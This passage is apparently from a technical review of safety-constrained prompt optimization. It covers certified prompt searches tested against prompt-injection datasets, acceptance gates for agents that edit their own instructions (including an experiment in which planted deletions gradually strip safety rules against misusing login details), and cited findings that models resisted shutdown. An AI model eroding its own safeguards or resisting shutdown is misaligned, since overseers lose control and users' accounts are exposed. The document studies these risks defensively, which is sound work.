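In both searches, one rewrite produced a certified prompt, but that prompt blocked about half of the harmless inputs. Later rewrites recovered most of the lost pass rate. At the 20% limit, the first certified prompt missed only 1% of attacks, so the search could relax it considerably and stay within the limit. Few people would want to deploy that first prompt, but it is a more useful starting point than no certified prompt at all.

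After 10 rounds, neither search improved its benign pass rate on the test. By round 40, the search with the 30% limit had found a prompt that missed fewer attacks, but only because that prompt also passed slightly more harmless inputs on the certification examples.

### Results of CPS and CRISP

The table below gives the main results in the same format. BIPIA contains malicious instructions hidden in otherwise harmless documents, and Deepset contains direct attacks in user messages. The last column gives results for ProTeGi, which, like APO, uses written criticism to search for prompts. ProTeGi has no missed-attack limit, so there is one result for each judge and dataset.

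| Judge and dataset | Limit | CPS | CRISP | ProTeGi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-mini, BIPIA | 10% | 0.06 / 0.84 | 0.02 / 0.58 | 0.19 / 0.80 |
| | 20% | 0.12 / 0.86 | 0.11 / 0.86 | |
| | 30% | 0.25 / 0.88 | 0.20 / 0.86 | |
| gpt-4o-mini, Deepset | 10% | None | 0.02 / 0.83 | 0.07 / 0.95 |
| | 20% | 0.05 / 0.97 | 0.13 / 0.95 | |
| | 30% | 0.16 / 0.96 | 0.11 / 0.96 | |
| gpt-5.4-mini, BIPIA | 10% | None | 0.01 / 0.78 | 0.15 / 0.78 |
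| | 20% | None | 0.14 / 0.85 | |
| | 30% | 0.17 / 0.86 | 0.18 / 0.89 | |
| gpt-5.4-mini, Deepset | 10% | None | 0.04 / 0.94 | 0.11 / 0.99 |
| | 20% | 0.09 / 0.99 | 0.05 / 0.99 | |
| | 30% | 0.15 / 1.00 | 0.09 / 1.00 | |

CRISP certified a prompt in all 12 settings, and every certified prompt from either method met its limit on the test. The same was true on two other tasks with a 30% limit, where the judge screened a model's replies for leaked system prompts or private information.

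To check the guarantee further, Jawad and colleagues ran CRISP on 50 different divisions of the BIPIA data. It certified a prompt 49 times at a 20% limit and all 50 times at a 30% limit, and every certified prompt met its limit. The divisions all draw on the same examples, so this is weaker evidence than 50 fresh datasets would provide. On average, the prompts missed 9% of attacks at the 20% limit and 15% at the 30% limit, about half of what was allowed, so CRISP may have blocked more harmless inputs than it needed to.

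The clearest example of this drawback is BIPIA with gpt-4o-mini at the 10% limit, where CPS's prompt passed 84% of harmless inputs and CRISP's passed 58%. CRISP's stricter test is probably part of the reason, since the CPS prompt missed 6% of attacks on the final test and might have failed a late check in CRISP. In the eight settings where both methods certified a prompt, CPS had the higher pass rate in three, CRISP in one, and they tied in four. CRISP's advantage was that it found a prompt when CPS couldn't.

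On Deepset with gpt-4o-mini, ProTeGi's uncertified prompt missed 7% of attacks and passed 95% of harmless inputs, compared with 2% and 83% for CRISP's prompt at the 10% limit. The test doesn't establish that ProTeGi's prompt meets that limit, though a developer reading only these figures might reasonably choose it. The prompt missed four of only 55 malicious examples, so at 90% confidence its true missed-attack rate could be as high as 14%. ProTeGi also missed more than 10% of attacks with the other three combinations of judge and dataset.

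CPS's two prompts for this judge and dataset show another drawback of a hard limit. Raising the limit from 20% to 30% increased the missed-attack rate from 0.05 to 0.16, while the benign pass rate on the test fell slightly. CPS switched prompts because the second did at least as well on the harmless certification examples. Once both prompts were certified, the difference in missed attacks did not affect the choice.

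The missed-attack rate also counts only one attempt at each attack. In a separate test, Jawad and colleagues gave an attacker up to 100 reworded versions of each of 30 BIPIA attacks and counted a miss if any version got through. CRISP's 10% prompt for gpt-4o-mini still missed at most two of the 30 attacks (7%), while GEPA's prompt missed 80%. The certificate doesn't cover repeated attempts, and the CRISP prompt had an advantage in this test because it blocked 42% of harmless inputs.

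### The missing comparison with a tuned penalty

The three prompt searches in the comparison, ProTeGi, GEPA and MIPROv2, all maximized average accuracy. None had a safety penalty tuned to meet a missed-attack limit. The results therefore show that certification is safer than ignoring the limit, but not that it is better than a well-chosen penalty weight.

Accuracy already gives missed attacks a fixed weight, which depends on the mix of malicious and harmless examples. If half the examples are malicious, missed attacks and blocked harmless inputs count equally, so maximizing accuracy is the same as using a weighted penalty with weight 1. BIPIA is close to an even split. Deepset's training part has 58 malicious and 74 harmless examples, which gives missed attacks a weight of 0.78. A developer could raise the weight directly or by counting each malicious example several times.

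The published figures suggest that a weighted penalty could sometimes select the same final prompt as a hard limit. Among all the prompts reported for BIPIA with gpt-4o-mini, any weight between about 0.4 and 6.5 selects the one that CPS certified at 10%. Like the earlier re-rankings, this comparison covers only the final choice, not the search.

A developer could also combine the two methods, because CPS accepts prompts from any generator. GEPA could generate the pool with a heavier penalty on missed attacks, and CPS could then certify the prompts. This might leave fewer empty sets without requiring CRISP's repeated checks, but Jawad and colleagues didn't try it.

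### Gates for agents that edit their own instructions

Some tool-using agents revise their own instructions as they gain experience. A program called an acceptance gate decides whether to keep each revision. A gate that checks safety considers revisions one at a time and rejects outright any that fail. The agent then keeps its current instructions, so a rejection can't leave it without any.

*SHE* (Qu, Mao and colleagues, 2026) applies such a gate to changes in an agent's system prompt, safety rules, stored safety lessons and tool permissions. An editing model studies the agent's failures and proposes a change. The gate accepts it only if the safety score rises and the task score doesn't fall. If the gate rejects the change, the editing model receives the reason, which gives it some guidance for the next attempt that plain rejection wouldn't provide.

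Over 20 rounds, the average success rate of attacks on the agent fell from 8.6% to 5.5%, and the share of tasks it completed under attack rose from 33.5% to 47.6%. The hand-written starting version had already reduced attack success from 34.6% to 8.6%, so most of the protection came before any automatic editing. GPT-5.5 both proposed the edits and judged their safety. Refusals of harmful requests also rose from 78.4% to 86.4% on a separate benchmark with a different judge, which gives some independent support.

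This gate can easily get stuck. If an agent started with prompt F from the Orthography pool, the gate would reject the other five prompts, because each is safer than F but has a lower task score. From E, it would accept a move to D, which has the same task score, but no move after that. The gate accepts only changes that improve safety without lowering the task score, so it rejects safer prompts even when the developer would gladly accept the lower score.

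*Enmo Safety* (2026) used a slightly different gate to test additions to the prompt of Claude Haiku 4.5. The gate accepted an addition that cut refusals of harmless requests from 33.3% to 26.7% and left unsafe behaviour at 1.1%. Qu and colleagues would have rejected this change, because safety didn't improve. The *Enmo Safety* gate rejected two other additions that would have raised unsafe behaviour to 2.2% and 3.3%. The three unsafe-behaviour rates match one, two and three cases out of 90, so a single case may have decided one of the rejections.

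Requiring a minimum gain can make a gate less sensitive to such small differences. *SafeEvolve* (Mao, Qu and colleagues, 2026) keeps a change only if the agent's average score rises by at least a set margin. It also rejects any change that worsens safety, ordinary task performance or the quality of tool use.

These extra checks catch many changes that look like improvements. *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (2026) reports 383 rejections based on replaying earlier cases. In 211 of them (55%), the change fixed the failure that had prompted it but damaged behaviour the gate was meant to protect, so a gate that tested only the original failure would have accepted it. Approving each change separately wasn't enough, because performance still declined as approved rules accumulated.

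A gate can also approve the gradual removal of safeguards. In *Masked Erosion* (2026), So, Liu and Long tested an agent with four overlapping rules in its instructions against using another person's login details. They repeatedly proposed deleting one of the rules. When the gate checked only task success, five of six runs ended with an agent that misused login details in more than 5% of cases. A gate that also tested each version 120 times for harm prevented this in all six runs.

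But that gate still allowed most of the redundant rules to be deleted. In five of the six runs, the final instructions were one deletion away from failing. When So and colleagues gave the final instructions to a weaker model, Qwen3-30B, it misused login details in 21% of cases. The remaining rules had been enough for the original model. Because the researchers planted the deletions, the experiment doesn't show how often an ordinary search would make them.

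So and colleagues also tried a gate that accepted a change only if the agent would remain safe after losing any one of its remaining rules. This reduced misuse with the weaker model to 4%. In four other runs, they let a language model rewrite the instructions freely but restored the safety rules after every edit, and misuse with the weaker model was 1.9%. Restoring the rules protects only the text the developer has marked as safety-related. In one of those runs, the rewriting model added a tip elsewhere that discouraged extra account checks.

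## Deb's comparison rules and safety-first ordering

Outright rejection can't rank two prompts that both miss the minimum refusal rate, so it can't guide a search that hasn't found a feasible prompt. Deb, in *An Efficient Constraint Handling Method for Genetic Algorithms* (1998; journal publication 2000), proposed three comparison rules that solve this problem without a penalty weight. Deb wrote them for engineering design problems, such as finding the cheapest beam that can carry a given load. At one setting of the threshold, the rules are almost the same as safety-first ordering.

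### Three rules for comparing two candidates

A genetic algorithm is a form of evolutionary search. In tournament selection, it draws two candidates at random and makes the better one a parent. Deb defines "better" with three rules:

1. A feasible candidate beats an infeasible one.
2. Of two feasible candidates, the one with the better objective score wins.
3. Of two infeasible candidates, the one with the smaller total violation wins.

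When prompts must meet a minimum refusal rate m, the objective is the task score T, and a prompt with a refusal score S below m has a violation of m − S. None of Deb's three rules uses both the objective and the violation in one comparison, so they don't need a penalty weight to put the two on the same scale.

Deb also expresses the rules as a single fitness score. Adapted to a task score, where higher is better, the fitness is T for a feasible prompt and

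T_worst − (m − S)

for an infeasible one. T_worst is the lowest task score among the feasible prompts in the pool, or 0 if there are none. The table applies this to the six Orthography prompts.

| Prompt | Task score | Refusal score | Fitness at m = 0.85 | Fitness at m = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.610 | 0.933 | 0.610 | −0.017 |
| B | 0.640 | 0.900 | 0.640 | −0.050 |
| C | 0.680 | 0.827 | 0.587 | −0.123 |
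| D | 0.690 | 0.800 | 0.560 | −0.150 |
| E | 0.690 | 0.793 | 0.553 | −0.157 |
| F | 0.710 | 0.440 | 0.200 | −0.510 |

At a minimum of 0.85, the rules rank B first, as outright rejection does. At 0.95, outright rejection returns nothing, but the rules rank A first because it comes closest to the minimum. The method is therefore a threshold rule when some prompt is feasible and a safety-first rule when none is. The rules no longer rank A first at 0.95 if the pool contains the prompt that refuses everything, because that prompt is feasible.

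The third rule separates this method from an earlier one by Powell and Skolnick. Their method also ranks every feasible candidate above every infeasible one, but it uses a penalized objective to compare infeasible candidates. With a minimum of 0.95 and a penalty weight of 0.1, that objective would rank D first among them, although D misses the minimum by 0.15 and A by only 0.017.

### Penalty weights and the welded beam

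Deb uses the design of a welded beam to show the problem with penalty weights. The beam has four dimensions to choose and five constraints, including limits on stress and deflection, and the best-known solution costs 2.38. With a penalty weight of 1, 13 of 50 runs produced no feasible design, and only three came within 10% of the best-known cost. With larger weights, every run produced a feasible design, but most ended more than 50% above that cost.

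According to Deb, a large penalty weight gives the first feasible design such an advantage that the population soon converges on it. His own rules give that design the same advantage, since it beats every infeasible design. He counters this with niching, which lets two feasible designs compete only if they are similar, and with random mutation.

Deb tested the method on nine problems with up to 13 variables and 38 constraints, running each 50 times. On the beam problem, all the longer runs with mutation came within 0.1% of the best-known cost. On the problem with 38 constraints, all 50 runs with niching and mutation beat the best previously published solution. On another problem, with eight variables, the best result was 0.15% above the optimum, compared with 4.66% for the best earlier method. A problem with three equality constraints was harder, and only 19 of 50 runs came within 1% of the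 optimum.

These results don't isolate the effect of the three rules, because Deb also represented designs as real numbers instead of strings of bits and combined parents with a method suited to real numbers. The change of representation evidently mattered a great deal. When he applied his rules to bit strings, no run came within 50% of the best-known beam cost, which is worse than the best runs with a penalty weight of 1.

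A two-variable problem gives a cleaner comparison because Deb ran his rules and Powell and Skolnick's method in the same real-number algorithm. With a weight of 1, Powell and Skolnick's method failed to find a feasible solution in 11 of 50 runs, settling instead on infeasible points with good objective scores. Deb's rules found a feasible solution every time. On the problem with 38 constraints, the older method did about as well as Deb's rules once its weight was large enough, but his rules avoid the need to find that weight.

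Deb and Agrawal, in *A Niched-Penalty Approach for Constraint Handling in Genetic Algorithms*, add that penalties which adapt during the search, as CAPO's later did, tend to work only on the problems they were designed for. But neither argument shows that the three rules suit prompts, because prompts are text rather than lists of real numbers, and Deb left problems with discrete variables for later work.

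### Using the rules in a prompt search

Researchers have since built the rules into many kinds of numerical search. *A Review on Constraint Handling Techniques for Population-based Algorithms* (2022) lists versions for genetic algorithms, differential evolution and particle swarms. *DE-2LS* (2026) still uses a rule of this kind to decide whether a new solution should replace the current best one.

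The same comparison would suit an agent that edits its own instructions. The gate in SHE gets stuck at prompt F, but Deb's rules with a minimum of 0.85 would accept any of the other five prompts, since each is either above the minimum or closer to it than F is. If those prompts came up again, the search would move on until it reached B.

*Self-evolving Agentic Customer Support System at LinkedIn* (2026) treats business rules as hard constraints in its prompt search, and either removes prompts that violate them or gives those prompts zero fitness. With zero fitness, a prompt that narrowly fails ranks no higher than one that fails badly, whereas Deb's third rule would favour the narrower failure as a parent.

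The rules can also save model calls. Deb points out that an engineer who finds a design infeasible doesn't work out its cost. A prompt search could run the harmful requests first and skip the task test for any prompt below the minimum. In the six-prompt pool, with the minimum at 0.85, only A and B would need task scores. The saving is smaller if the rewriting model needs examples of task failures from the infeasible prompts. A search that rejected infeasible prompts outright could stop testing a prompt even sooner, once the model had failed to refuse 23 of the 150 harmful requests, but Deb's third rule needs the full count to rank those prompts.

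With more than one threshold, the search has to add up different kinds of violation, which reintroduces a form of weighting. Suppose a developer wants a refusal score of at least 0.95 and an over-refusal rate of at most 0.10. Prompt X has a refusal score of 0.90 and an over-refusal rate of 0.10, while prompt Y has 0.94 and 0.12. The raw violations add up to 0.05 for X and 0.03 for Y, so the search ranks Y higher.

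Deb rescales violations, usually dividing each by its limit, so that no one constraint dominates. The totals are then 0.053 for X and 0.211 for Y, so X wins. But if the developer writes the same safety requirement as a failure rate of at most 0.05, the totals become 1.0 and 0.4, and Y wins again. The way the limits are written therefore sets a weight that the developer didn't choose.

A variant in *Hybridization of interval methods and evolutionary algorithms for solving difficult optimization problems* (2020) partly avoids this by first comparing the number of violated constraints and using the amount of violation only to break ties. X would win under this rule because it breaks one limit and Y breaks two, even though Y breaks both by very little.

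### Safety-first ordering on raw refusal scores

Safety-first ordering has no threshold to set. It nearly matches Deb's rules with a minimum refusal rate of 1, where the search ranks prompts with any failures by refusal score and uses task scores only among prompts with perfect refusal scores. The only difference is that when two prompts have the same refusal score below 1, safety-first ordering compares their task scores, while Deb's third rule leaves them tied.

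In the SoS results for Taxonomy of Animals, APE's prompt has a task score of 0.790 and a safety score of 1.000, while the SoS prompt with equal weights has 0.990 and 0.993. Safety-first ordering selects APE's prompt, giving up 0.20 in task score for a safety difference of one reply in 150 requests, which a second test could easily reverse.

The number of test requests also affects how much the task score matters. With ten harmful requests, many prompts have the same refusal score, so the search ranks them by task score. With 10,000, ties are rare and the task score hardly ever matters. Adding requests to improve the safety test therefore makes the search less sensitive to task performance, even though the developer's preference between safety and task performance hasn't changed.

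By contrast, once the search finds a prompt with a refusal score of 100%, meaning it refuses every test request, no prompt with even one failure can replace it. If many prompts reach 100%, they tie on safety and the search compares them only on task performance. SoS and PromptBreeder both reached this point on Sentiment Analysis.

A prompt that refuses all 150 requests in a test could still, at 95% confidence, fail on up to about 2% of similar requests. If a prompt that fails on 2% and one that fails on 0.1% both passed the test, the search would treat them as equally safe. To distinguish them, the developer would need harder requests or more of them.

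In any finite test, a large enough penalty weight produces the same ranking as safety-first ordering. One refusal out of 150 changes the weighted penalty by w/150, where w is the weight, and task scores differ by at most 1, so any weight above 150 reproduces the ordering. In the six-prompt pool, any weight above about 0.91 ranks the prompts from A to F, the same as safety-first ordering.

### Tolerances and cycles

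The search could soften the ordering by treating refusal scores as equal when they differ by no more than some tolerance. The task score would then decide between prompts whose refusal scores differ by too little to measure reliably. However, if the search applies the tolerance to one pair of prompts at a time, prompt A can beat B, B can beat C, and C can beat A.

Take a tolerance of 0.04 and three invented prompts:

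| Prompt | Task score | Refusal score |
|---|---|---|
| P | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Q | 0.65 | 0.87 |
| R | 0.70 | 0.84 |

Q beats P because their refusal scores are within 0.04 of each other and Q has the higher task score. R beats Q for the same reason. But P beats R because their refusal scores differ by 0.06 and P is safer. Each of the three loses to another, so none is best. The same thing happens with real prompts at a tolerance of 0.08, where B beats A, C beats B and A beats C.

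The final winner then depends on the order of testing. If the search always keeps the winner of the latest comparison, testing P, Q and R in that order selects R. The order R, Q, P selects P, and the order P, R, Q selects Q.

In a longer search, the same rule can gradually reduce safety. Each new prompt may have a slightly better task score than the current one and a refusal score 0.03 lower, which is within the 0.04 tolerance. After ten such steps, the refusal score has fallen from 0.90 to 0.60.

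The search can fix this by comparing every prompt with the safest one instead of comparing prompts in pairs. It finds the highest refusal score in the pool, keeps every prompt within the tolerance of that score, and returns the kept prompt with the highest task score. In the invented pool, P is the safest at 0.90, so the search keeps P and Q, drops R, and returns Q. In the six-prompt pool, with a tolerance of 0.04, it keeps A and B and returns B.

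This is in effect a minimum refusal rate that depends on which prompts are in the pool, so adding or removing a losing prompt can change the result. If P were missing, Q would be the safest prompt, R would be within 0.04 of it, and R would win. The gradual loss of safety can therefore return if the search discards P after one round and recalculates the cutoff in the next. Measuring the tolerance from the highest refusal score in the whole search prevents this. But a prompt that refuses everything would then set the cutoff at 0.96 for the rest of the search, which is another reason to limit over-refusal.

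### The axioms for lexicographic preferences

The case for safety-first ordering comes from decision theory. In the standard theory of von Neumann and Morgenstern, a person compares lotteries, which are options whose outcomes have known probabilities. If the comparisons satisfy four axioms, a single number called utility can represent them, and the person should choose the option with the highest expected utility. Completeness means the person can compare any two lotteries, and transitivity rules out cycles like the one above. Independence means that mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportions, doesn't change which of the two is better.

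The fourth axiom, continuity, permits trade-offs. If p is at least as good as q, and q is at least as good as r, some mixture of p and r must be exactly as good as q. So however bad r is, a small enough chance of it must be acceptable in return for a better outcome the rest of the time. Hausner proved in 1954 that preferences still have a utility representation without continuity, but each option may need a list of numbers, compared lexicographically, instead of a single number.

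Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, replace continuity with an axiom they call Safety First. It assumes an outcome so bad that any chance of it, however small, makes an option worse than every safe option. Continuity still holds among the safe options. From these assumptions they derive a two-part comparison. Let α be the probability that an option is safe and p the lottery it gives when it is, and let β and q be the same for another option. The first option is at least as good exactly when

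α > β, or α = β and p is at least as good as q.

Shakerinava and colleagues extend the result to Markov decision processes, a standard model of an agent that acts over many steps with uncertain results. They assume memorylessness, meaning that past events either leave preferences about the future unchanged or make the agent indifferent to what follows. Under a further condition on how future rewards are discounted, some fixed, non-random policy is best from every starting point. By contrast, an agent that maximizes reward under a limit on average risk may have to randomize its actions, and its best policy can depend on where it starts.

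A limit on average risk violates independence as well as continuity, as the six-prompt pool illustrates. With a minimum refusal rate of 0.85, B is feasible and C isn't, so B is better. Suppose the developer instead sends half of all requests to A and the rest to either B or C. The mixture with B has a task score of 0.625 and a refusal score of 0.917, and the mixture with C has 0.645 and 0.880. Both are feasible, so the mixture with C is better. Safety-first ordering ranks B above C both alone and when mixed with A.

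That consistency is useful to an agent that makes many decisions in a row, but it matters less to a developer who picks one prompt and uses it for everything. The theory also compares true probabilities, while a prompt search produces only estimates. A's refusal score is 0.033 above B's, which is roughly one standard error of the difference if each prompt had its own sample of requests, so someone who accepts every axiom could still reasonably doubt that A is safer than B.

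### When a developer would accept an exchange

The main objection to safety-first ordering is that it forbids any trade-off between safety and usefulness. Shakerinava and colleagues acknowledge that it suits only objectives that can't be traded off, and that such cases may be less common in practice. They add that a simpler, single-number reward may be enough when the environment is known and fixed.

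Most developers of general assistants trade some safety for usefulness. They could always use a prompt that refuses everything, so anyone who instead deploys a more useful prompt with a refusal score of 0.99 has made that trade. Test sets such as SALAD-Bench also contain requests of very different severity, and it is hard to argue that one more piece of misinformation is infinitely worse than any number of failed tasks.

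The argument is stronger for a narrow requirement. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, apply it to an AI agent that a person has told to shut down. If the agent adds the value of obeying to the value of finishing its task, a valuable enough task can outweigh the instruction. Benavoli and colleagues therefore give the shutdown instruction lexical priority, so that no task can compensate for evading it. The agent's preference for shutting down also has to depend on what the person says, because an agent that always valued being shut down would try to get itself shut down.

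They suggest that the system prompt, which the developer writes, could have the same priority over the user's messages. Writing such a priority into a prompt doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it, so a prompt search would have to measure whether it does. Benavoli and colleagues cite an experiment in which most models were more likely to resist shutdown when the instruction to allow it was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message.

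A developer could use safety-first ordering for the few most serious requests and a minimum refusal rate for the rest. Many prompts would tie on such a small set, so in practice the model would have to refuse every request in it, and the other scores would then decide between the tied prompts.

### Gated scoring in language-model systems

A limited literature search found no prompt optimizer that ranks by refusal score first, and no direct test of that rule against a weighted penalty or a minimum refusal rate. *A Survey of Automatic Prompt Optimization with Instruction-focused Heuristic-based Search Algorithm* (2025) describes two ways to optimize a prompt for several objectives. One improves them in turn, as SoS does, and the other improves them together and then looks for Pareto-optimal prompts.

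Two searches from late 2026 emphasize safety without using a safety-first ordering. *Validation-Guided Prompt Selection for Differential Morphing Attack Detection* (2026) looks for prompts that detect face images blended from photos of two people. It ranks prompts using a fixed weight of 3 for missed attacks and 1 for wrongly rejected genuine images. A prompt that misses one percentage point more attacks than another can therefore still rank higher if it wrongly rejects over three points fewer genuine images. *Harmony Harness* (2026), which evolves the code around a model as well as its prompts, explicitly treats safety as a separate objective rather than a feasibility condition, and searches for a range of trade-offs.

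The closest comparison of a weighted sum with something stricter comes from training a model. Jampani, Mishra and Ekbal (2026), in *AUDITPLAN*, trained small models to write a short hidden plan before each answer. The plan labels the request as harmless, a jailbreak or an attempt to extract secret text, and states whether the model will answer. One version of the training reward was a weighted sum of five scores, for safety, leakage, the plan, helpfulness and format. The other, FAITHGATE, added a base reward that depends on the plan and the answer together:

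| Plan | Safe answer | Unsafe answer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | +2.0 | −2.0 |
| Readable but wrong | −0.5 | 0 |
| Malformed | 0 | 0 |

On a three-billion-parameter model, the gated reward cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 24.0% with the weighted sum to 11.6%. Over-refusal fell from 11.0% to 2.0%, and leaks of protected text fell from 1.0% to 0.36%. The gated figures are averages over three training runs, and the test had 300 requests of each type. Jailbreaks and over-refusal probably both fell because a plan is correct only if it also labels harmless requests as harmless. A gate on refusals alone would not reduce over-refusal.

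FAITHGATE's condition is a correct plan, and it still adds the five weighted scores to the base reward, so it isn't a safety-first ordering. In one case, the base reward is even higher for an unsafe answer than for a safe one. After a readable but wrong plan, an unsafe answer earns 0 and a safe one loses 0.5, so the weighted safety score has to make up the difference.

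## Stochastic ranking and the epsilon method

Under Deb's rules, any prompt that meets the minimum refusal rate outranks every prompt that misses it. Once a search has found a few feasible prompts, an infeasible one with an excellent task score has little chance of becoming a parent. Two other methods from evolutionary computation give such prompts a better chance, because the prompts' descendants may be both feasible and better at the task. Stochastic ranking ignores violations in randomly chosen comparisons. The epsilon method tolerates small violations early in the search and gradually reduces that tolerance to zero.

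### How stochastic ranking works

Runarsson and Yao (2000), in *Stochastic Ranking for Constrained Evolutionary Optimization*, start with the difficulty of choosing a penalty weight. A weight that is too high discourages the search from exploring infeasible solutions. This matters most when the feasible solutions form separate regions, because a search that moves in small steps can cross between them only through infeasible solutions, which Runarsson and Yao compare to bridges.

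Runarsson and Yao also point out that when a search selects by rank, the weight affects the search only by changing the ranking. Below a certain weight, the objective determines every comparison, and above a higher weight, the violation does. Between those two weights, the weight sets how many comparisons each determines. They drop the weight and control this balance directly with a probability, p.

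The procedure puts the candidates in random order and works down the list, comparing neighbours:

1. If both are feasible, the one with the better objective score goes first.
2. If at least one is infeasible, the procedure draws a random number between 0 and 1. Below p, the better objective score goes first. Otherwise, the smaller violation does.
3. At the end of the list, the procedure starts again from the top. It stops when a full pass changes nothing, or after a set number of passes.

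Suppose the minimum refusal rate is 0.90, p is 0.45, and three of the Orthography prompts start in the order C, F, B. The first draw is 0.30, so the method compares C and F by task score and moves F above C. The next draw is 0.80, so it compares C and B by violation and moves B above C. In the second pass, a draw of 0.60 moves B above F, and a draw of 0.20 leaves F above C. The order is now B, F, C, although a third pass could change it again. Deb's rules would always put F last of these three, because its refusal rate is by far the furthest below the minimum.

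When p is 0, the procedure gives the same order as Deb's rules, apart from ties. When p is 1, it ignores refusals. Changing the units of either score has no effect because each comparison depends only on which score is higher, which is an advantage over a weighted penalty.

Using the same p for every violation is a drawback in a safety search. C misses the minimum of 0.90 by 0.073 and F misses it by 0.460, but each has the same chance of being compared with B on task score alone.

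### Results on 13 benchmark functions

Runarsson and Yao tested the method on 13 mathematical functions with known or best-known solutions. Each generation had 200 candidates, of which the best 30 became parents. They made 30 runs per function, each lasting up to 1,750 generations, or 350,000 evaluations. With p at 0.45, the search found the optimum in every run on six functions. It outperformed a leading earlier method on all but one function, with a quarter as many evaluations.

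To check that the good results came from the ranking, Runarsson and Yao ran the same search with a penalty that grew over time. The best, median, mean and worst results were better with stochastic ranking on ten of the 13 functions. A steeper penalty schedule narrowed the gap on most functions, but stochastic ranking still did better overall.

Setting p to 0.45 is a reasonable default, but it wasn't the best setting for every function. Raising p to 0.475 generally led to better solutions, but on one function the search found a feasible solution in only six of 30 runs. Values above 0.5 gave poor results because they favour the objective over feasibility.

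The runs with p at 0 are the most useful for judging whether to relax Deb's rules. They did worse than the runs at 0.45 on six functions and about as well on the other seven. Four of the six have equality constraints, which require a quantity to equal an exact value. Feasible solutions to such a problem form a thin surface, so almost any small change to one makes it infeasible. A minimum refusal rate is an inequality, and a prompt can exceed it by any amount. The benchmarks therefore give only a weak reason to expect stochastic ranking to beat Deb's rules in a search with one refusal threshold.

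A fifth function supports the argument about bridges more directly, because its feasible solutions lie in many separate small spheres. But its best solution is the same with or without the constraints, so a search can reach it by ignoring them. This will be true of few prompt searches. In the six-prompt pool, for example, a search that ignores refusals ends at F.

The effect of p also depends on the number of comparisons. A candidate with the best objective score and the worst violation wins each comparison with probability p. With p = 0.45 and independent comparisons, it would win most of its 199 comparisons in a population of 200 about 8% of the time, but most of its five comparisons in a pool of six about 41% of the time. The same p therefore favours feasible solutions less reliably in a small pool, so a prompt search would probably need a lower value.

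A later book chapter, *Constrained Evolutionary Optimization*, treats penalty methods as different ways of selecting candidates. It attributes the success of stochastic ranking to the fact that it adds few local optima, which are places where a search can get stuck because every nearby solution ranks lower. In *An Adaptive Tradeoff Model for Constrained Evolutionary Optimization*, Wang et al. (2007) instead use different selection schemes at different stages of the search. They report results on 13 benchmark functions that match or beat those of stochastic ranking.

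### The epsilon method

Takahama and Sakai (2008), in *Constrained Optimization by ε Constrained Differential Evolution with Dynamic ε-Level Control*, relax the constraint by a fixed amount at each stage instead of at random. For a minimum refusal rate m, let v be a prompt's violation, which is m − S if the prompt misses the minimum and 0 otherwise. With a tolerance of ε, prompt 1 beats prompt 2 if

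T₁ > T₂, when v₁ and v₂ are both at most ε, or when v₁ = v₂;

v₁ < v₂, in all other cases.

The epsilon method treats violations up to ε as zero. This is the same as applying Deb's rules with a minimum of m − ε, except that the epsilon method uses task scores to break ties between equal violations. It also avoids the cycles that arise when a search applies a tolerance to each pair of prompts, because it measures every violation from the same fixed threshold.

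The tolerance shrinks on a schedule:

ε(t) = ε(0) × (1 − t/K)^c for t < K, and 0 from then on.

Here t is the generation, K is the generation at which the tolerance reaches zero, and c controls the shape of the decline. Takahama and Sakai set K to half the length of the run, so the constraint applies in full during the second half.

The table shows how this works in the six-prompt pool with a final minimum refusal rate of 0.90.

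| Tolerance | Effective minimum | Top prompt | Task score | Refusal score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.40 | F | 0.710 | 0.440 |
| 0.10 | 0.80 | D | 0.690 | 0.800 |
| 0.08 | 0.82 | C | 0.680 | 0.827 |
| 0 | 0.90 | B | 0.640 | 0.900 |

If the pool never changes, the relaxed stages don't affect the result, because B wins once the tolerance reaches zero. The method can help only if F, D or C produces a better feasible prompt while F, D or C still ranks highly.

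These tolerances are hand-picked. Takahama and Sakai instead sort the first population from smallest to largest violation and set the initial tolerance to the violation of the solution one fifth of the way down. In this pool, that solution would be A or B, which are both feasible, so the tolerance would be zero from the start.

Takahama and Sakai tested the method on the four equality-constrained functions from the earlier benchmark. They combined it with differential evolution, which creates new solutions by adding the difference between two existing solutions to a third. Each run used 200,000 evaluations, and all 25 runs on each function reached the best-known value. They also tried a dynamic schedule, which shrinks the tolerance faster when most of the population is within it. This reduced the evaluations needed by about half on three functions and by a quarter on the fourth. But the fastest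 version failed in six of 25 runs on one function, probably because the tolerance shrank before the search had found the right region.

The epsilon method's results were more consistent than those of stochastic ranking, which used 350,000 evaluations. On one function, where lower is better, the worst run reached 0.054 with the epsilon method and 0.439 with stochastic ranking. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the tolerance, because the underlying search algorithms also differ. It also uses the stochastic ranking results for p = 0.45, although Runarsson and Yao reported a noticeable improvement on this function at p = 0.475.

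Takahama and Sakai say that many problems need no tolerance, and that a constant ε of zero is enough. They recommend controlling the tolerance for problems with equality constraints. A prompt search with several thresholds may be closer to such problems, since only a narrow range of prompts may make the model refuse enough harmful requests without also refusing too many harmless ones.

### A budget of 48 rewrites

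A default CAPO run has six rounds, each with up to four parents and two rewrites per parent, which gives at most 48 new prompts. The actual total is probably 40, because Dong and colleagues start from a single prompt and draw parents without replacement, which limits the first round to one parent and the second to three. A full stochastic ranking run makes more than 7,000 times as many evaluations.

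Evaluating a prompt also takes far more computation than evaluating a formula. If a prompt search ran 150 harmful requests and 50 task examples for each candidate, 350,000 evaluations would take 70 million model calls. A full run of SoS used about 12,000. Takahama and Sakai's recommended dynamic schedule averaged about 19,500 evaluations even on a benchmark function with two variables.

The numbers aren't directly comparable, because a language model can improve a prompt far more in one step than a random mutation can improve a list of numbers. The rewriting model reads the failures and can add a whole paragraph to address them. In the longer CRISP searches, one rewrite was enough to produce a certified prompt.

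Large rewrites also weaken the case for bridges. A numerical search may need many infeasible generations to cross a gap, while a rewriting model can add a rule about harmful requests to F and get a feasible prompt immediately. F is still worth keeping for its wording, but perhaps only for a round or two. The search could also show the model F's text when it rewrites B, and then F wouldn't need to rank highly.

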